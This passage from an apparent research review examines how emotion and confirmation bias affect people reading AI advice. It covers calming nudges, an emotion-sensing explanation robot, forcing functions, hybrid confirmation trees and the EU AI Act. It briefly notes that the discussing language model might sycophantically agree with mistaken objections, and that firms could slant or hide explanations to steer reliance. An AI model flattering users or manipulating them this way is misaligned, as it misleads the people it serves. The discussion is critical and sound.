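The man with the health app might read his result more accurately if he were calmer, if the app explained the result differently, or if he used the app differently. Calming him can remove only the bias that his anxiety adds. The other two changes could also reduce ordinary confirmation bias in readers who are already calm. Most of the evidence for these changes comes from studies that did not try to change participants' emotions.

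### Calming the reader

*Can AI Regulate Your Emotions?* (Lammert, 2025) studied how explanations and a brief emotion-regulation nudge affect angry people's use of AI advice. The nudge, which only some participants read, told them to stay neutral and approach the experiment objectively and analytically. Lammert then made all the participants angry and gave them the lottery task with advice from an AI system. The advice came with a guided explanation (the top three features), an emotional explanation or no explanation.

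Published accounts differ on whether the nudge affected decisions. In her dissertation, Lammert reports that people who read it relied more on the advice, and that reliance seemed highest when they also received an explanation. The *Emotion-sensitive Explanation Model*, by Bielefeld researchers who had worked with her on earlier experiments, reports that in the same study the nudge changed people's emotions but had no significant effect on their decisions.

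Both accounts could be right if they refer to different measures. Suppose a participant first chooses risk level 4, the system recommends 8, and she settles on 5. Her weight of advice is 0.25, but she hasn't adopted the recommendation. A nudge that caused many small moves like hers would raise the average weight without much changing how many people adopted the recommendation. Lammert ran the experiment, so her account deserves more trust than a one-sentence summary. But she calls the result an association in one place and a significant increase in another, so it is safest to treat the effect on reliance as uncertain.

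Even a clear increase in reliance wouldn't show that people judged better. The lottery has no correct answer, and in tasks that do have one, following more advice helps only if the AI is right more often than the user when they disagree. Lammert warns against encouraging uncritical acceptance, which could lead to misdiagnoses in a hospital. The nudge may also have worked without reducing anyone's anger, because people who have just read that they should be objective may think following a computer is objective. If so, it should increase reliance just as much in calm people, but the experiment had no calm group.

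A 1984 experiment by Charles Lord and colleagues gives another reason to doubt that telling people to be objective reduces confirmation bias. Students with strong views on the death penalty read two studies of it with opposing results. Telling them to be as objective and unbiased as possible made no difference to how unevenly they judged the studies, but asking them to consider whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had produced the opposite result did reduce the bias. The man with the app could ask himself whether he would find a reason convincing if it had lowered his risk instead of raising it. That question should also help readers who are calm, though a very frightened reader may not have the patience for it.

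Timing is another problem. Lammert's participants read the nudge before anything had made them angry, but many people open a symptom checker or complain to a chatbot because they are already upset. *Managing Anger* (2026) addresses this situation by using AI to help angry people reappraise what upset them. The AI also validates their feelings, which is meant to make this help more effective.

Calming people can also do harm. If an app soothes a frightened man who had expected good news, he may ignore its warning to see a doctor. Calming frightened users should reduce the bias in those who expect bad news but could increase it in those who expect good news, so the effect is hard to predict without information about what the user expects.

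It may be better to help people notice where a feeling came from, as the question about the weather seemed to do in Schwarz and Clore's telephone survey. An app could ask whether anything else is worrying the user before it shows a result. This wouldn't remove any fear that the result itself caused. Asking takes almost no time or effort, but later surveys cast doubt on the weather finding, so designers would need to test the app's question before relying on it.

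### Checking understanding when a reader reacts

The *Emotion-sensitive Explanation Model* is a design for a system that changes its explanation when the user seems surprised or irritated. It borrows from research on grounding, the process by which people in a conversation make sure they have understood each other. A listener normally nods, carries on or asks what the speaker meant. The system looks for physical reactions instead, because a confused user may not say anything. It works in five steps:

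1. The user answers a questionnaire about attitudes to risk and makes a first lottery choice.
2. The virtual robot Floka explains one feature while software monitors the user's face and a smartwatch records heart rate variability. If nothing unusual happens, Floka goes on to the next feature.
3. If the system detects a reaction, Floka asks whether the user sees a problem with the explanation. A language model then discusses it with the user, and can repeat the point, rephrase it, draw a contrast or change the focus.
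4. Once the user understands the feature, Floka checks whether they have strong reservations about it. If they do, the system can show what it would have concluded without that feature.
5. After the last feature, the user makes a final choice.

Step 4 includes its last part because a feature may be misleading. A system might classify a woman as cautious partly because of her sex, using data from a time when women had less control over their money. She could understand this fully and still be right to object. The aim is a well-informed decision, whether or not she agrees with Floka.

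The design depends heavily on its trigger. If facial arousal peaks as often as it did in the experiment by Richter and colleagues, who used the same detection rule, a user who hears ten features would have three to six extra discussions. Many would be unnecessary, because peaks are only weakly related to misunderstanding. Suppose that 45% of explanations produce a peak, and that people understand two-thirds of those and three-quarters of the rest, which is close to what Richter and colleagues found. For 1,000 explanations, that gives:

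| | Understood | Not understood |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, so Floka starts a discussion | 300 | 150 |
| No peak, so Floka moves on | 413 | 137 |

Two-thirds of the discussions would be with people who had understood, and almost half of the misunderstandings would go unnoticed. Floka could instead ask every user what each feature meant. That would take 1,000 short questions rather than 450 discussions, and it wouldn't need a camera.

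A more serious problem is that people may show little reaction when they interpret something the way they expected to. The man who takes his normal cholesterol as bad news isn't surprised, because he expected bad news. A system triggered by surprise or irritation will mostly question people about reasons that clash with their expectations, and not about the ones they accepted too easily.

Removing disputed features could make confirmation bias worse. Suppose the app explains again that the man's cholesterol lowered his risk, and he still doesn't believe it. The app then offers an estimate that leaves out cholesterol. This estimate is higher, and he takes it as proof that he was right to worry. Showing the result without a feature he readily accepted, such as his father's heart attack, would give him a fairer picture. The language model running the discussion could also be sycophantic and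 agree with a mistaken objection.

The design addresses emotion directly and could help people whose confusion shows on their faces, but its creators left the evaluation to a future user study. Paderborn University still lists an interactive system of this kind as a goal of its current project on arousal. The project also aims to make users aware that arousal may be affecting them, so that both they and the system can intervene.

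The system is meant to keep people moderately aroused, because they should understand explanations best at that level. Paderborn University reported a U-shaped result in which moderately aroused people were the least likely to follow AI advice. If both hold, the system, if it works, could help people understand explanations better and also make them less likely to follow the advice, so it would be a mistake to judge it by how much people rely on the AI.

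*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving people reasons for an AI system's answer when their trust in it is low. Showing reasons to everyone may lead to overreliance, because long written explanations can persuade people who don't check them. People who are about to dismiss the answer may benefit more from seeing the case for it. This approach could help with any unjustified resistance to contrary advice, whether or not emotion causes it.

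### Deciding before seeing the advice

Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three cognitive forcing functions with 199 people. Participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with just showing an explanation, and they helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than people who don't. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

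Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's may reduce overreliance without reducing confirmation bias, because it gives them a view to compare with the AI's but also one to defend. In an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was accurate. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Committing first can therefore help when the AI is wrong, but it can also lead people to reject correct advice.

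Neither experiment varied emotion. An angry user may defend a recorded answer harder, while an anxious one may give it up readily, as anxious people did with human advisers. Having to wait could also annoy someone who wants to know whether their chest pain is dangerous, adding to the emotion behind the bias. Researchers could test whether emotion changes the effect by making some people angry and others calm, then randomly assigning who must answer before seeing the advice.

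An app could ask people to give a probability instead of a diagnosis. Someone who begins to doubt their answer can then lower "70% pneumonia" to 50% without admitting a mistake, instead of having to either change the diagnosis or stand by it. The app could also ask what evidence would change their mind before it shows any. This may make the evidence harder to dismiss later, but it adds a task for someone who may already be struggling to concentrate.

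### Letting another person settle disagreements

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a procedure called a hybrid confirmation tree, in which people don't have to weigh AI advice against their own opinion. A person and an AI system each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie with an independent judgment.

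Berger and colleagues simulated this with data from ten earlier experiments, in which 1,229 people made over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. Using the tree led to more accurate decisions than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets. The gain ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with an overall estimate of about 4.5 points.

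The gain came from cases of disagreement. People who had formed an opinion and then saw contrary advice adopted it only 34% of the time when it was right, and they kept their own answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. Tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. In 1,000 average cases, the person and the AI would disagree in about 340, and the AI would be right in 210 of those:

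| How the disagreement ends | Correct when the AI is right (210 cases) | Correct when the AI is wrong (130 cases) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person sees the advice and decides | 71 | 104 | 175 |
| A second person breaks the tie | 149 | 61 | 210 |
| Everyone accepts the AI's answer | 210 | 0 | 210 |

On these averages, always accepting the AI's answer would do as well as the tree, so the extra accuracy in the table comes mainly from people resisting the AI less. Berger and colleagues still make a good argument for keeping people involved on legal and ethical grounds, since a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can take responsibility for a decision.

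People switched to the AI's answer in only about 29% of the disagreements, although the AI was right in 62% of them. The resistance looks like confirmation bias, but these figures don't show how much of it was unjustified. Anyone who knew the 62% figure and had no other information about the case should have switched every time. Participants often had other information, though, and many probably didn't know how reliable the system was.

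A simple calculation shows where emotion could still cause errors. If h is the accuracy of the first person, a that of the AI and t that of the tiebreaker, and all three make mistakes independently, then:

accuracy of the tree = h × a + h × (1 − a) × t + (1 − h) × a × t

The terms cover three cases: the first person and the AI are both right, only the first person is right and the tiebreaker agrees, or only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees. If both doctors are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, the tree reaches about 83% accuracy. If the first doctor saw the advice and accepted or rejected it at the average rates above, accuracy would be about 75%.

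Suppose the first doctor is upset. If this only makes her more stubborn, it doesn't affect the tree, because nobody asks her to reconsider. If it lowers the accuracy of her first judgment to 60%, the tree is still 79% accurate with a calm colleague as tiebreaker, but its accuracy falls to 74% if the colleague is equally upset and inaccurate. The man with the app could ask his wife to break the tie, but she may share his fears, and then their mistakes wouldn't be independent either. So the procedure should help with both ordinary and emotion-induced bias, as long as the second person doesn't share the first one's expectations or feelings.

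In most cases, the tree kept its advantage even when the AI advice included explanations. Berger and colleagues compared it with 16 versions of such advice, and it was more accurate than 11, about equal to two and worse than three. The three cases where it was worse all involved spotting fake hotel reviews, where people without help were right only 51% of the time, so a person breaking ties was practically guessing and added nothing useful.

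The main drawback is the time a second person must spend breaking ties, which occurred in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A hospital could reserve its most experienced doctors for these cases, since the tree worked best with a skilled tiebreaker and, with a poor one, could do worse than ordinary AI advice. Someone using an app alone at home has no colleague to break the tie.

The tree makes a patient's diagnosis more accurate but doesn't help him understand it. He still has to read the reasons after the doctors decide, and he may still think that his cholesterol counted against him.

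### The costs of sensing emotion

A system that adapts to people's emotions has to detect them first. In the lottery experiment by Schütze and colleagues, facial expressions revealed too little, although heart rates differed between anxious and happy people. But a difference between groups can be of little use for judging one person. Suppose the average rise in heart rate is 0.8 standard deviations higher in anxious people than in happy people, which psychologists would call a large effect. With equal numbers of both, a system that labelled everyone above the midpoint as anxious would be right only about 66% of the time, and it would try to calm many people who were happy.

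The data are also very personal. A camera that runs while someone reads about their risk of heart disease records how they react to bad news about their health, which an insurer or advertiser might want to know. A system can limit the privacy risk by analysing the video on the user's phone and deleting it immediately, or by asking people how they feel instead of filming them.

A company could also use such a system to steer people. Thommes and colleagues found that more aroused people gave more weight to advice when it came with its three main reasons, while calmer people gave more weight to advice without reasons. A company could therefore increase reliance on its advice by showing the reasons to more aroused customers and hiding them from calmer ones, who are probably best able to evaluate them.

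Slanting explanations to steer people toward better decisions does not help everyone. *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (2024) analysed an experiment in which a system did this automatically. Users who went along with the AI benefited, but some users distrusted it, and the slanted explanations led them to choose the opposite of what it suggested.

Telling people what the system has detected would at least let them object. *I think you need help! Here's why* (2024) studied a game in which software offered hints in response to players' facial expressions. Explaining why a hint had appeared affected players' trust in the detection of their expressions, but not their trust in the suggested moves. People may therefore follow advice prompted by a misread frown, even after they learn why it appeared.

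Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Outside these settings, the Act allows emotion recognition but requires organisations that use it to inform the people concerned. It also classes such systems as high-risk, which means they must meet stricter requirements that take effect later than the ban.

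The emotion-sensitive explanation system looks for surprise and irritation in people's faces. The EU AI Act bans inferring emotions this way at work and in education, so an online course in the EU couldn't use the system to help students follow an explanation, and a bank couldn't use it on staff who review loan decisions. The Act allows an exception for medical or safety reasons, but the exception is narrow under the European Commission's guidelines and doesn't cover general monitoring of employees' stress. A hospital that wanted to use the system on its doctors might argue that it qualifies because misread advice endangers patients. The ban doesn't cover someone who uses such an app at home, and the Act exempts systems that researchers develop and use solely for science.

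The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and heart rates. According to the Commission's guidelines, it doesn't apply to systems that infer emotions from the content of text. If Marta complains about her colleague to a chatbot on her work computer, the chatbot can infer from her words that she is furious and adjust its answer.
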